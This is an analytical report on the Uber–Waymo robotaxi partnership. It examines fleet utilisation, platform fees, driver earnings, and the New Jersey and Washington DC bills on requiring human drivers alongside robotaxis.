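The platform's incentive also changes with the time of day. Gao (2024) found that a company with both its own cars and flexible drivers tends to favour its cars when the market has plenty of them, but may favour the drivers when cars are scarce, because a few more drivers then make a large difference. Uber does not own Waymo's cars, so it has less reason to favour them than a company has to favour its own.

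*Uber's Conundrum*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a simulation of ride-hailing in New York by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, using 1.1 million trips taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. With 13,000 human drivers and no robotaxis, the platform served 93% of ride requests. As it added robotaxis and gave them priority, drivers earned less and began to leave. The platform ended up with 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, and served 84% of requests. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square but 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island.

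The simulated platform left more people without a ride because serving them wasn't worth the cost of more cars. Running 500 cars in the invented city is the same choice. Uber could use the result to argue that riders need human drivers, but it also suggests that a robotaxi-only fleet can be profitable while turning people away. The simulation covers only two hours around midday, so it can't show how well either kind of fleet would meet demand on a Saturday night.

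Two other models are less relevant to Waymo. In *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (2019), a platform chooses drivers, robotaxis or a mixture depending on what the robotaxis cost. When it makes the most profitable choice, every car has a ride, so the model doesn't cover idle cars. Siddiq and Taylor, in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, studied competing platforms and found that access to robotaxis can reduce their profits. This happens when the platforms own the cars and the cars are expensive, or when individuals own the cars and they are cheap. The finding is a warning for Uber as it buys its own fleets, but it has little bearing on a partnership in which one large company owns the cars.

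### How busy Uber says the cars are

In May 2025, Uber reported that each of its roughly 100 Waymos in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of the city's drivers, according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Outperforming 99% of Human Drivers in Austin* (2025). That August, Khosrowshahi said the same of the average Waymo in Austin and Atlanta (Axios, 2026).

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because most drivers work part-time, while a robotaxi can work for most of the day and night. Uber estimates in its white paper that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, and Waymo's cars there are on Waymo's own app. On any app, Waymo's cars would probably do more work than nearly every driver.

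Uber made a more useful comparison in February 2026, when it estimated that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta made about 30% more trips per day than those in other major markets, and more than twice as many as those in Los Angeles. It said the figures had stayed stable as the fleet and service areas grew. Uber can count trips on its own platform but had to estimate the rest, and Khosrowshahi told analysts the comparison used "publicly available data".

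Another estimate in the same document weakens the claim. Robotaxis in Los Angeles make about 50% fewer trips per day than those in San Francisco, where Waymo fills its cars without Uber. Twice the Los Angeles rate would therefore only about match San Francisco's. Depending on how Uber averaged the other markets, its figures put the cars in Austin and Atlanta between level with San Francisco and 30% above it.

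Waymo's earnings on each platform also depend on prices. Uber said robotaxi trips in San Francisco generally cost at least 15% more than an equivalent UberX, while those in Los Angeles cost about 20% less. In Austin, riders pay the ordinary Uber fare. These figures provide a rough estimate of the highest fee Uber could charge with Waymo still earning more per car than through its own app, if costs and trip lengths were the same.

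| If Waymo's app in Austin and Atlanta did as well as | Trips per car, as a share of Uber's | Price against UberX | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 77% to 100% | 15% higher | 12% at most, possibly none |
| The average of other major markets | 77% | Same, by assumption | 23% |
| Los Angeles | 50% at most | 20% lower | 60% or more |

Uber's platform is therefore good value for Waymo if Austin and Atlanta are like Los Angeles, and bad value if they are like San Francisco. Uber says, probably correctly, that most of America is unlike San Francisco, which has short trips, high incomes and residents who are keen on technology. But Waymo will enter Austin and Atlanta with a local reputation that it didn't have when it entered Los Angeles.

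Trips per car also depend on fleet size. In mid-2026, Austin and Atlanta together had about 400 Waymos, which could draw on all of Uber's local customers. A fleet that small can take the easiest rides and leave the rest to human drivers. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* describes a similar approach on Waymo's own app in San Francisco, where Waymo runs a small fleet to "skim" the busiest periods. Sacra, an outside source, estimates that Waymo keeps about 63% of its revenue there after the direct costs of the rides.

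A later figure is higher but less reliable. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, an investor site's paraphrase of Uber's August 2026 earnings call, reports that Uber's partners "often" reach around 30 trips per car per day, compared with Waymo's national average of about 18. If all 400 cars in Austin and Atlanta made 30 trips, they would provide 12,000 rides a day instead of about 7,000 at the national average. But the remark covered Uber's partners in general, and their average could be lower than 30.

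Waymo's cars have spare time elsewhere. The Driverless Digest's analysis of Californian regulatory data, cited by Sherwood News, found that the cars drove roughly 30% of their miles while waiting between trips, although that share had fallen. The figure measures distance, so it excludes time spent parked and can't be compared directly with utilisation.

### Waiting times and total trips

Uber estimated in February that riders in Austin and Atlanta waited about 25% less for a robotaxi than riders in other major markets. The comparison favours Uber, because an Uber rider whose nearest Waymo is far away gets a human driver, and that wait presumably isn't counted. On Waymo's own app, the same rider would have to wait for the distant car.

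This does help Waymo in one way. Its cars spend less time driving to distant pickups, because human drivers handle those trips.

Uber also reported that in the fourth quarter of 2025, peak-hour waits in San Francisco were at least 25% longer for robotaxis than for an Uber. It said that the robotaxis were "starving for demand" in quiet hours and that spending on promotions had risen during the year. One would expect this of a fleet that is too small for peak hours and too large for quiet ones. But these claims come from a competitor, and they don't show that the fleet is unprofitable.

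The growth in Uber's total trips is weaker evidence for a shared platform than the company suggests. Uber said that trip growth in Austin and Atlanta had accelerated because new customers joined and existing ones rode more often. But it also said that its trips were growing faster in San Francisco, where its app had no robotaxis, than in the rest of the country. If Uber grows quickly both with and without Waymo's cars, growth alone can't show what the partnership added.

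### What independent data show

The independent data for Austin mostly come from the service's first month. YipitData, a research firm that tracks spending through customers' receipts, found that Waymos provided 20% of Uber's rides in the city in the last week of March 2025, according to TipRanks' *Google-Backed Waymo (GOOGL) Is Quickly Gaining Market Share in Austin*. CleanTechnica (2025), using the same firm's data, reported that Waymo started more than 80% faster in Austin than in San Francisco over the first 27 days.

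Uber's customer base probably helped, since Waymo didn't have to persuade anyone in Austin to download a new app. But CleanTechnica pointed out that Waymo's technology was much less mature when it began in San Francisco. Some early riders in Austin may also just have been curious.

Waymo started more slowly in San Francisco, but by June 2025 it had 27% of the market there, according to YipitData figures reported in The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Sacra later put Waymo's share at about 25% and Uber's at 55%. These are shares of the whole San Francisco market, so they aren't comparable with the 20% of Uber's rides in Austin. They show that Waymo can attract a lot of customers without Uber.

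Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* used credit card data to report that over 33% of Waymo's customers were still returning 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23% of Uber's and 14% of Lyft's. People who tried a robotaxi more than three years ago were probably unusually enthusiastic, so later customers may be less loyal.

Earnest Analytics also found that Uber users were spending 7.5% less on Uber four quarters after their first Waymo ride. A later comparison makes it less certain that Waymo took this business from Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Riders who adopted Waymo's app took 11% more trips in total, and they cut their Uber trips at nearly the same rate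 as riders who never tried it. Waymo's app seems to have created new rides as well as taking some from Uber. The sample included only 268 Waymo users, whom YipitData describes as unusually heavy early adopters.

Axios, citing Business Insider, reported that a significant number of Uber customers in Austin and Atlanta cancel rides with human drivers in the hope of getting a Waymo. These customers would probably download Waymo's app in 2028. Their cancellations also waste drivers' time, a drawback of the hybrid network that Uber's figures on robotaxi use don't reflect.

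Independent price data help little here. Obi (2026), which compares ride-hailing prices, found in January that Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometre in the San Francisco Bay Area, less than half of what Waymo, Uber and Lyft charged. Those Teslas still carried a safety driver. The result suggests robotaxi fares may fall as competitors arrive, which would make idle cars harder to afford on either kind of app. Comparable independent figures on prices and waiting times in Austin and Atlanta do not appear to be public.

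On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of Uber's claim. Its platform probably keeps a small fleet busier than a new app would in its first months. There is much less reason to think that any extra rides from Uber would cover a substantial fee once Waymo's own app is established. Waymo also wants to deal with riders directly, and could leave for that reason even if Uber's platform paid slightly better.

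### What "unsustainable financial terms" could mean

Uber has its own complaint about money, which Mandayam and Rooprai quote as "unsustainable financial terms". The coverage doesn't say which terms Uber meant.

Uber's platform fee may be too small to cover the work Uber does. Besides finding riders, Uber pays for fleet management, and its partner Avomo had more than 200 staff looking after the 400 cars. Suppose each worker costs $50,000 a year, an invented figure. The staff alone would then cost about $3.80 a ride at 18 rides per car per day, or about $2.30 at 30 rides. A 20% fee on a $12 fare, roughly Waymo's average revenue per ride on Sacra's figures, would bring in $2.40. In this example, Uber would lose money at 18 rides a day and barely cover the staff costs at 30, before paying any rent.

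The contract might instead guarantee Waymo a minimum payment per car, mile or hour. Uber would then bear the loss when rides are short or demand is low, because it charges riders its ordinary fare. This would be one way to provide the usage commitment that Freund, Lobel and Zhao recommend, and it would explain why Uber is unhappy and Waymo is not. Neither company has said that such a guarantee exists.

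A third explanation is that Waymo has supplied too few cars. Just Auto reports that Uber complained of limited deployment. A depot built for many more cars is expensive to run for a few hundred, so terms that looked reasonable when the companies expected growth could become a burden if the fleet stays small. If this explanation is right, Uber might be content with the same terms and a larger fleet.

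The cost of covering for Waymo in bad weather seems less likely to be the main problem. In February, Uber told shareholders that it had removed robotaxis from its network during winter storms in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas "without any noticeable impact on the customer experience". That statement also fits poorly with Uber's reported complaint five months later that cars became unavailable in bad weather.

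Khosrowshahi's public remarks about robotaxi profits don't settle the matter. On the February call he said Uber was getting "good positive margins" that were fair to both sides, but he was talking mainly about deals Uber was then making with other partners. In November he told CNBC that robotaxi rides earned Uber less than rides with human drivers and would take time to catch up, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBER CEO Targets 700 Fully Driverless Vehicles By Year-End*. Robotaxi rides could earn less and still be profitable, so he might not have meant that Uber was losing money on Waymo's cars.

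Stephanie Brinley, an analyst at Mobility Global, said that companies have yet to prove that running a robotaxi fleet costs less than paying drivers, according to Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026). If robotaxis currently cost more than drivers, there may be no fee that leaves both Waymo and Uber with a good profit.

Outsiders can't check Uber's complaint that the terms are unsustainable. They would need to know the platform fee, any guaranteed payments and how the companies divide the depot costs, but the contract is secret and neither company reports the partnership separately in its accounts. Uber may also want better terms if the companies renew the contract, which gives it a reason to call the current ones unsustainable even if they aren't.

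If Uber is losing money, any new contract would have to pay it more or give it less to do. Either change would raise Waymo's costs on the shared platform, just as Waymo's own app becomes available in both cities.

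## Whether the law should require human drivers alongside robotaxis

From January 2028, Waymo can avoid Uber's terms in Austin and Atlanta by taking bookings through its own app. In places that don't yet allow robotaxis, Uber has lobbied for laws that would require any company offering driverless rides to offer rides with human drivers on the same platform. Such laws could prevent Waymo from running fully driverless services and selling the rides itself, as it wants to do. The two companies' positions came into conflict in New Jersey and Washington, DC, in 2026.

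### The 85% proposal in New Jersey

In July 2026, WIRED reported that an Uber lobbyist had circulated proposed language for a New Jersey law. The proposal would require human drivers to complete 85% of all rides for three years on any platform offering driverless rides, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

The human drivers would be in their own cars. Sheera (2026), in *Uber Is Suddenly Sticking up for Workers’ Rights Now Robotaxis Are Here*, incorrectly wrote that Uber wants them seated in the robotaxis. The confusion may come from an earlier New Jersey bill that required a person in the driver's seat of every robotaxi for three years. Waymo opposed that bill in November 2025, saying it would delay the company's launch in the state until at least 2028, according to New Jersey 101.5.

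The bill now before the legislature (S1677 in the Senate and A3968 in the Assembly) does not include Uber's language. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot. A company could remove the person from the driver's seat once its cars had covered 50,000 miles on the state's public roads without causing a major incident. The company would need at least $5 million in liability coverage, and its cars would need cameras and two other kinds of sensor.

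The sensor rule would exclude Tesla, whose robotaxis rely on cameras alone. Tesla is campaigning against the bill, according to *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras, so the rule should not exclude them.

The bill also requires the state's transport commissioner to write guidelines keeping robotaxis off the road during extreme weather and power cuts. This addresses part of Uber's argument about reliability without mandating a hybrid network.

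The Senate bill has made little progress since May, when the transport committee adopted the current text. In November it was still with the budget committee, according to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*. The Assembly version went to that chamber's appropriations committee on 1 June, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026).

### What 85% would mean for an app without drivers

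If human drivers must complete 85 of every 100 rides, a platform needs about 5.7 human-driven rides (85 ÷ 15) for each driverless one. An app with no human drivers therefore could not offer any driverless rides.

Waymo's app has no human drivers. To sell 10,000 driverless rides a week in New Jersey, Waymo would have to arrange about 57,000 with human drivers, which would mean building a ride-hailing service like Uber's. Otherwise it could put its cars on another company's platform or stay out of the state. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that analysts expect the rule to push Waymo, Tesla and Zoox onto other companies' apps.

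Those apps don't have to be Uber's, since Lyft also has human drivers. But the rule would allow the most driverless rides on the platform with the most human-driven ones, and Uber is much larger than Lyft nationally. Each platform could add driverless rides equal to about 18% of its human-driven rides, so a company with three times as many human-driven rides as Lyft could offer three times as many driverless ones.

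Uber might have exceeded the limit had it applied in Austin, where YipitData estimates that Waymos provided 20% of Uber's rides within a month of launch. A statewide limit would have been easier to meet, because human drivers still handle every ride outside the robotaxi area. Published accounts of the New Jersey proposal don't specify which area the limit would cover.

### The Washington, DC, bill

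Washington, DC, lets companies test self-driving cars only with a person behind the wheel. On 1 May 2026, Charles Allen, chair of the DC Council's transport committee, and two colleagues introduced a bill to allow commercial driverless rides from January 2028. Waymo backed the bill and Uber opposed it.

Under the bill, a three-year permit would have cost an operator $6 million, made up of a $1 million application fee and a $5 million permit fee. The application fees for an ordinary ride-hailing service in the District total $5,500, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. Each company would also have paid 15 cents per mile driven and carried $5 million in insurance. After administrative costs, half the revenue would have gone to public transport and half to training for drivers at risk of losing work.

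The mileage tax was meant to discourage driving without passengers, according to WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026). Uber and Lyft drivers also cruise without passengers, but they would not have paid the tax. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* asked the Council to tax all types of vehicle equally.

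Allen published a revised bill in November, two days before the committee voted on it. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes the changes.

| Term | Bill of May 2026 | Revision of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per car |
| Mileage tax | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Cars per company | 200, which the transport department could later raise | 200, which only new legislation could raise |
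| Cars across the city | No total given | 800 |
| Right to organise | Not included | Ride-hailing drivers and contractors who maintain robotaxis |

The committee split 3–3 on 12 November, which defeated the bill. Ibrahim reports in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* that Council chair Phil Mendelson, Christina Henderson and Allen voted for it. Zachary Parker, Elissa Silverman and Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, voted against.

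The opponents said they wanted robotaxis in the city eventually. Lewis George objected that the technology was still being tested and that DC should not be a "guinea pig", according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. She also said she wanted her administration to work with Allen to get deployment right, so another attempt is likely after she takes office in January.

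The bill was defeated, as Uber wanted, but Uber did not get the law it sought. Rogers' detailed account of the revised bill mentions no requirement for a hybrid network, and the members who voted against the bill gave other reasons.

### Whether the fees would have favoured Waymo

Uber argued that the DC bill could give Waymo a de facto monopoly, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns*. This argument has some force because, under the original fees, a small company would have paid the same $6 million as a large one.

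Spread over three years, the permit would have cost $2 million a year, which Waymo could have absorbed but a start-up could not. A company running 200 cars at Waymo's national average of about 18 rides a day each would have paid roughly $1.50 per ride. A company with 20 equally busy cars would have paid about $15 per ride, more than the roughly $12 that Waymo seems to collect for an average ride.

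The May bill's test-mileage rule also suited Waymo. It required a company to drive 250,000 test miles inside the District before applying. By July, Waymo said it had driven more than 300,000 there, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. A rival starting with 20 cars, each driving 50 miles a day, would have needed more than eight months to reach the minimum.

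Clubic reports that Waymo supports high permit costs for new operators, which hurt Uber's smaller partners. It doesn't quote Waymo saying so, and a company can support a bill without supporting its permit costs. Industry witnesses at the July hearing did object to the mileage tax, the fleet cap and the ban on paid rides before 2028, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026).

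Uber is less convincing when it speaks for its larger partners. Amazon owns Zoox, and Uber has committed more than $10 billion to robotaxis. Either could pay $6 million to enter the capital if it had cars ready to carry passengers. For most of Uber's partners, the lack of such cars is a bigger obstacle than the fee.

The November revision removed most of the problem. A company with 20 cars would have paid $30,000 in fees, and one with 200 cars would have paid $165,000. Even if charged every year, the fees would come to less than 25 cents a ride for either company. No company could run more than 200 of the 800 cars the city would allow, so Waymo could not have filled the quota alone. It might still have been the only operator at first, but that would have been because its competitors weren't ready.

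A hybrid network would not have lowered the fees. If Uber was worried about the fees, it could have asked the Council to cut them, as the local chamber of commerce did, according to WTOP News.

### The unions' own reasons

Several unions also opposed the DC bill. According to Sheera, the Financial Times reported that Uber was working with unions in Washington and New Jersey. This is a change for Uber, which fought collective bargaining for its drivers in Seattle. Its president, Andrew MacDonald, acknowledged that the company's new interest in protecting drivers "might feel ironic".

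The property service union 32BJ SEIU represents security officers, cleaners and airport workers, many of whom drive for Uber or Lyft as a second job. Crystal Middleton, a security officer, told the Council that she drives for five or six hours after a nine-hour shift. Her employer had cut overtime, and she needed the money for groceries and her phone bill.

The Machinists union, whose members include tens of thousands of ride-hailing drivers, argued that drivers spend their wages locally and that robotaxis would send the money to investors in Silicon Valley, according to the Star-Telegram's *Labor sounds the alarm on Washington, D.C., driverless car bill*. The union also feared for public transport workers. Parker shared that concern, saying his friends in labour were worried because the bill allowed driverless vehicles with up to ten seats.

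The Teamsters represent professional drivers, including some who get health insurance through their jobs. Their local president, Bill Davis, said the bill's safeguards "fail to protect workers", according to Teamsters Local 639's *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026).

The unions mostly want fewer robotaxis, or none until workers have better protection, while Uber expects to put about 120,000 on its own network, so none of this amounts to support for Uber's plan. Jaime Contreras, 32BJ's executive vice-president, said that if he had his way, robots would never come to the city. The union's president, Manny Pastreich, said "we'll take it" of Uber's opposition, but added that he wasn't going to depend on it.

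The November revision might have divided the unions and Uber, because it gave drivers the right to organise, which the unions want and Uber has resisted elsewhere. But the unions still objected that the Council was rushing.

Uber may need the unions more than they need Uber, since they have also resisted robotaxi bills without its help in other places. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* lists seven states where such bills have failed and reports that unions were successfully resisting them in many states.

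### Whether one robotaxi replaces four drivers

Javi Correoso, Uber's policy chief, told a DC Council roundtable that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. In its white paper, Uber made the narrower claim that one robotaxi in California "does the work of about four drivers". A car can do the work of four drivers without displacing four drivers if some of its passengers would not otherwise have called a driver.

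The number also depends on how long the drivers work. The average Waymo gives about 125 rides a week. If a human driver completes two rides an hour, an invented but plausible rate, one Waymo does 62.5 hours of a driver's work each week.

| Hours each driver works per week | Drivers displaced if no rides are new | If a quarter are new | If half are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
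| 20 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Uber's figure of four drivers per Waymo fits drivers who work about 16 hours a week, which is believable because most of its drivers and couriers work part-time. Measured in 40-hour weeks, one Waymo does the work of one or two people, so any Council member who took the figure to mean four lost full-time jobs was mistaken.

Part-time work still matters. Middleton's evening driving pays for necessities, and losing it would hurt her even though she has another job.

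The number of new rides is harder to establish. YipitData's small sample of Uber customers who adopted Waymo's app suggests that many of their Waymo rides were new, but The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* cites early data showing Waymo taking market share from both Uber and Lyft. Both findings can be true, because Waymo's share rises whether it adds rides to the market or takes them from competitors.

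Uber probably creates fewer new rides per robotaxi than a robotaxi-only app does, because it sends Waymos to riders who ordered an ordinary trip. If Uber is right that robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta are also busier than elsewhere, each one there takes over more of drivers' work. A network that mixes drivers and robotaxis can protect drivers by needing fewer robotaxis, but each robotaxi may displace more drivers.

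Robotaxis would have replaced a modest amount of human driving in DC at first. If every robotaxi ride had replaced one with a human driver, the 800 cars in the revised bill would have done the work of about 3,100 people driving 16 hours a week, or 1,250 driving full-time. Fischer and Reinstein put the District's gig workforce at about 35,000, which presumably includes couriers.

Waymo promised that its local workforce would grow from dozens to hundreds. At Avomo's staffing rate in Austin and Atlanta, 200 Waymos would create about 100 depot jobs while doing the work of about 310 full-time drivers. Waymo would also hire other workers, but the new jobs would probably not make up for the driving jobs lost. Uber concedes the same about the industry in general in its white paper.

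### Drivers' earnings in Austin and Atlanta

Khosrowshahi has gone further than the white paper's claim of steady earnings. He said on a podcast that drivers in Austin and Atlanta were "making more money", according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have reported lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits between rides since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Liza Ramsey, who spoke for the union at the City Council in August, said it had no combined figures, only anecdotes and screenshots that members share on WhatsApp. She added that petrol, insurance and repair costs could be part of the cause.

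Waymo's fleet also looks too small to have cut pay across the region. Austin and Atlanta together had about 400 Waymos in mid-2026, and Austin had 300 in April, so Atlanta probably had around 100. Atlanta's cars would do the work of about 400 part-time drivers. The competition could affect drivers who depend on trips around downtown and Buckhead, but would hardly be noticeable in the outer suburbs.

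Uber's claim is also incomplete, because its average excludes people who needed a second job and couldn't get started on Uber. Khosrowshahi told Fast Company in June that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect earnings. If robotaxis take some rides and fewer people join, each remaining driver can earn as much as before while drivers as a group earn less.

Independent figures come mainly from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' work and pay, and they don't clearly support either side. From July 2024 to July 2025, pay per trip fell 5.3% in Austin and rose 3.4% nationally, according to Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* The Star-Telegram reports the 5.3% as a fall in hourly pay, possibly by mistake. Waymo had been on Uber's app for less than five months of that period, with no more than about 100 cars for most of that time, so other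 causes probably contributed to the fall in Austin.

Later figures are more favorable to Uber. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported in January that drivers' hourly pay was falling in three of five robotaxi cities. The Star-Telegram names Los Angeles and San Francisco, where Waymo uses only its own app, as two cities where pay fell in late 2025. If both reports describe the same figures, pay fell in only one of the three cities where Uber offered Waymos (Atlanta, Austin and Phoenix).

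By the second quarter of 2026, driver earnings in San Francisco no longer fit Uber's argument. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The typical fare was unchanged, but the platform fee had dropped from 19.0% to 10.2%. Ride-hailing companies may have given drivers a larger share of each fare to compete with Waymo. If so, a separate robotaxi app can leave the remaining drivers better off, at Uber's and Lyft's expense.

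Platform fees also fell in Atlanta, from 18.4% to 13.1%, and Austin's fell by about the same proportion as the five-city average. Across the five cities, bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18, so drivers gained a net 70 cents a trip. Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets. The higher quarterly earnings in San Francisco might also reflect longer hours.

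### The arguments for and against a quota

Uber's best argument for a quota is that it guarantees drivers time to adjust. The New Jersey proposal would cap robotaxis at 15% of a platform's rides for three years, however quickly the technology improved. Training funds can't guarantee that time, and drivers who work a few evenings a week are unlikely to retrain as robotaxi technicians.

Requiring human drivers might also win political support for robotaxis. Uber denies being hostile to robotaxis and says hybrid networks would bring them to the public sooner, according to Clubic. That seems at odds with its opposition to DC's bill, but the bill failed by one vote. Parker said he supported robotaxis but was worried about existing jobs. A guaranteed share of rides for human drivers might have changed his vote, and a slow start might be better for Waymo than none. The committee never voted on such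 a version, so nobody can know.

But a cap on the number of robotaxis would also slow their spread. The DC revision would have limited Waymo to 200 cars without specifying whose app they used. The Atlanta drivers' union wants caps too, along with a ban on airport pickups and a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to fund training and grants. With about 100 cars, the fee would raise only $325,000 to $650,000 a year. Waymo has offered a much larger fund of $20 million for displaced drivers, but it depends on Waymo's goodwill.

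The monopoly argument should be taken seriously because Waymo is far ahead of its competitors. If it entered a city alone and enough human drivers quit, riders could be left with one company and high fares. Research on shared platforms supports this concern under some conditions.

But the 85% rule would be a poor way to protect competition. Waymo could reach riders only through a company with a large supply of human drivers, which in most US cities means Uber or Lyft. Uber could then charge Waymo more for access. If Waymo's app did as well in Austin and Atlanta as it did in San Francisco, a platform fee above about 12% would give Waymo good reason to leave Uber. In a state with the 85% rule, Waymo could only switch to Lyft or leave the state.

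Greg Rogers, the policy analyst who described the DC revision, called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve a company's interests. According to Clubic, the consultant Grayson Brulte made the same accusation and said Uber was trying to buy time. A remark by Uber's chief product officer, Sachin Kansal, gives the accusation some support. He said Uber was "laying down the race tracks" for several robotaxi companies, and if Uber's network were the only one available, it could charge all of them to use it.

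The Next Web slightly overstates the laws' effect when it says they would force robotaxis onto Uber's app, since Lyft would qualify too. Lyft has the same interest in a hybrid network, yet Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026) reports that its policy manager, Marissa Tuell, told the DC Council she expected robotaxis and drivers to coexist as bank tellers and cash machines do. If she is right, the law doesn't need to require human drivers alongside robotaxis.

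Waymo calls hybrid rules unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven ride-hailing, according to HRD's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*. Waymo's argument answers Correoso, who told the Council that riders should have a legal right to choose an Uber with a human driver, because riders in San Francisco already have that choice without a quota. The argument is a weaker answer to the drivers, who want to know whether there will still be enough work in five years.

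A quota would also limit choice for riders who prefer to ride alone. Conner Cummings, who spoke at the DC hearing for a disability organisation, said many autistic people would feel more comfortable without a stranger driving them. Other disabled riders need a driver's help, but they can book a human driver with or without a quota.

Together, the arguments justify some help for drivers and perhaps a temporary limit on robotaxis, but not an 85% quota. The published accounts don't explain how that figure was derived. The quota's most certain effect would be to stop Waymo from using its own app.

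### Lobbying in Congress

Waymo spent more than $1 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, about as much as Uber, according to Ars Technica. It had spent $520,000 in the same quarter of 2025 and $930,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to filings listed by Legilist. Its total for the first half of 2026 was at least $1.93 million, close to the $2.22 million it spent in all of 2025.

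Waymo has mostly been catching up with Uber's lobbying spending rather than exceeding it. The figures also leave out lobbying in New Jersey and DC, where the two companies fought over hybrid networks, so they don't show which company spent more on that issue.

Waymo and Tesla asked for national rules at a Senate hearing in February 2026. A national law could override some state restrictions, but it might not stop a state from adopting Uber's quota. Federal regulators generally oversee vehicle design and safety, while states and cities regulate commercial ride-hailing, according to eWeek. A rule about who must provide 85% of an app's rides looks more like ride-hailing regulation. Unless Congress explicitly addresses such quotas, Waymo may have to fight the same proposal again, since Uber says it will promote hybrid networks in other states as they write their laws.
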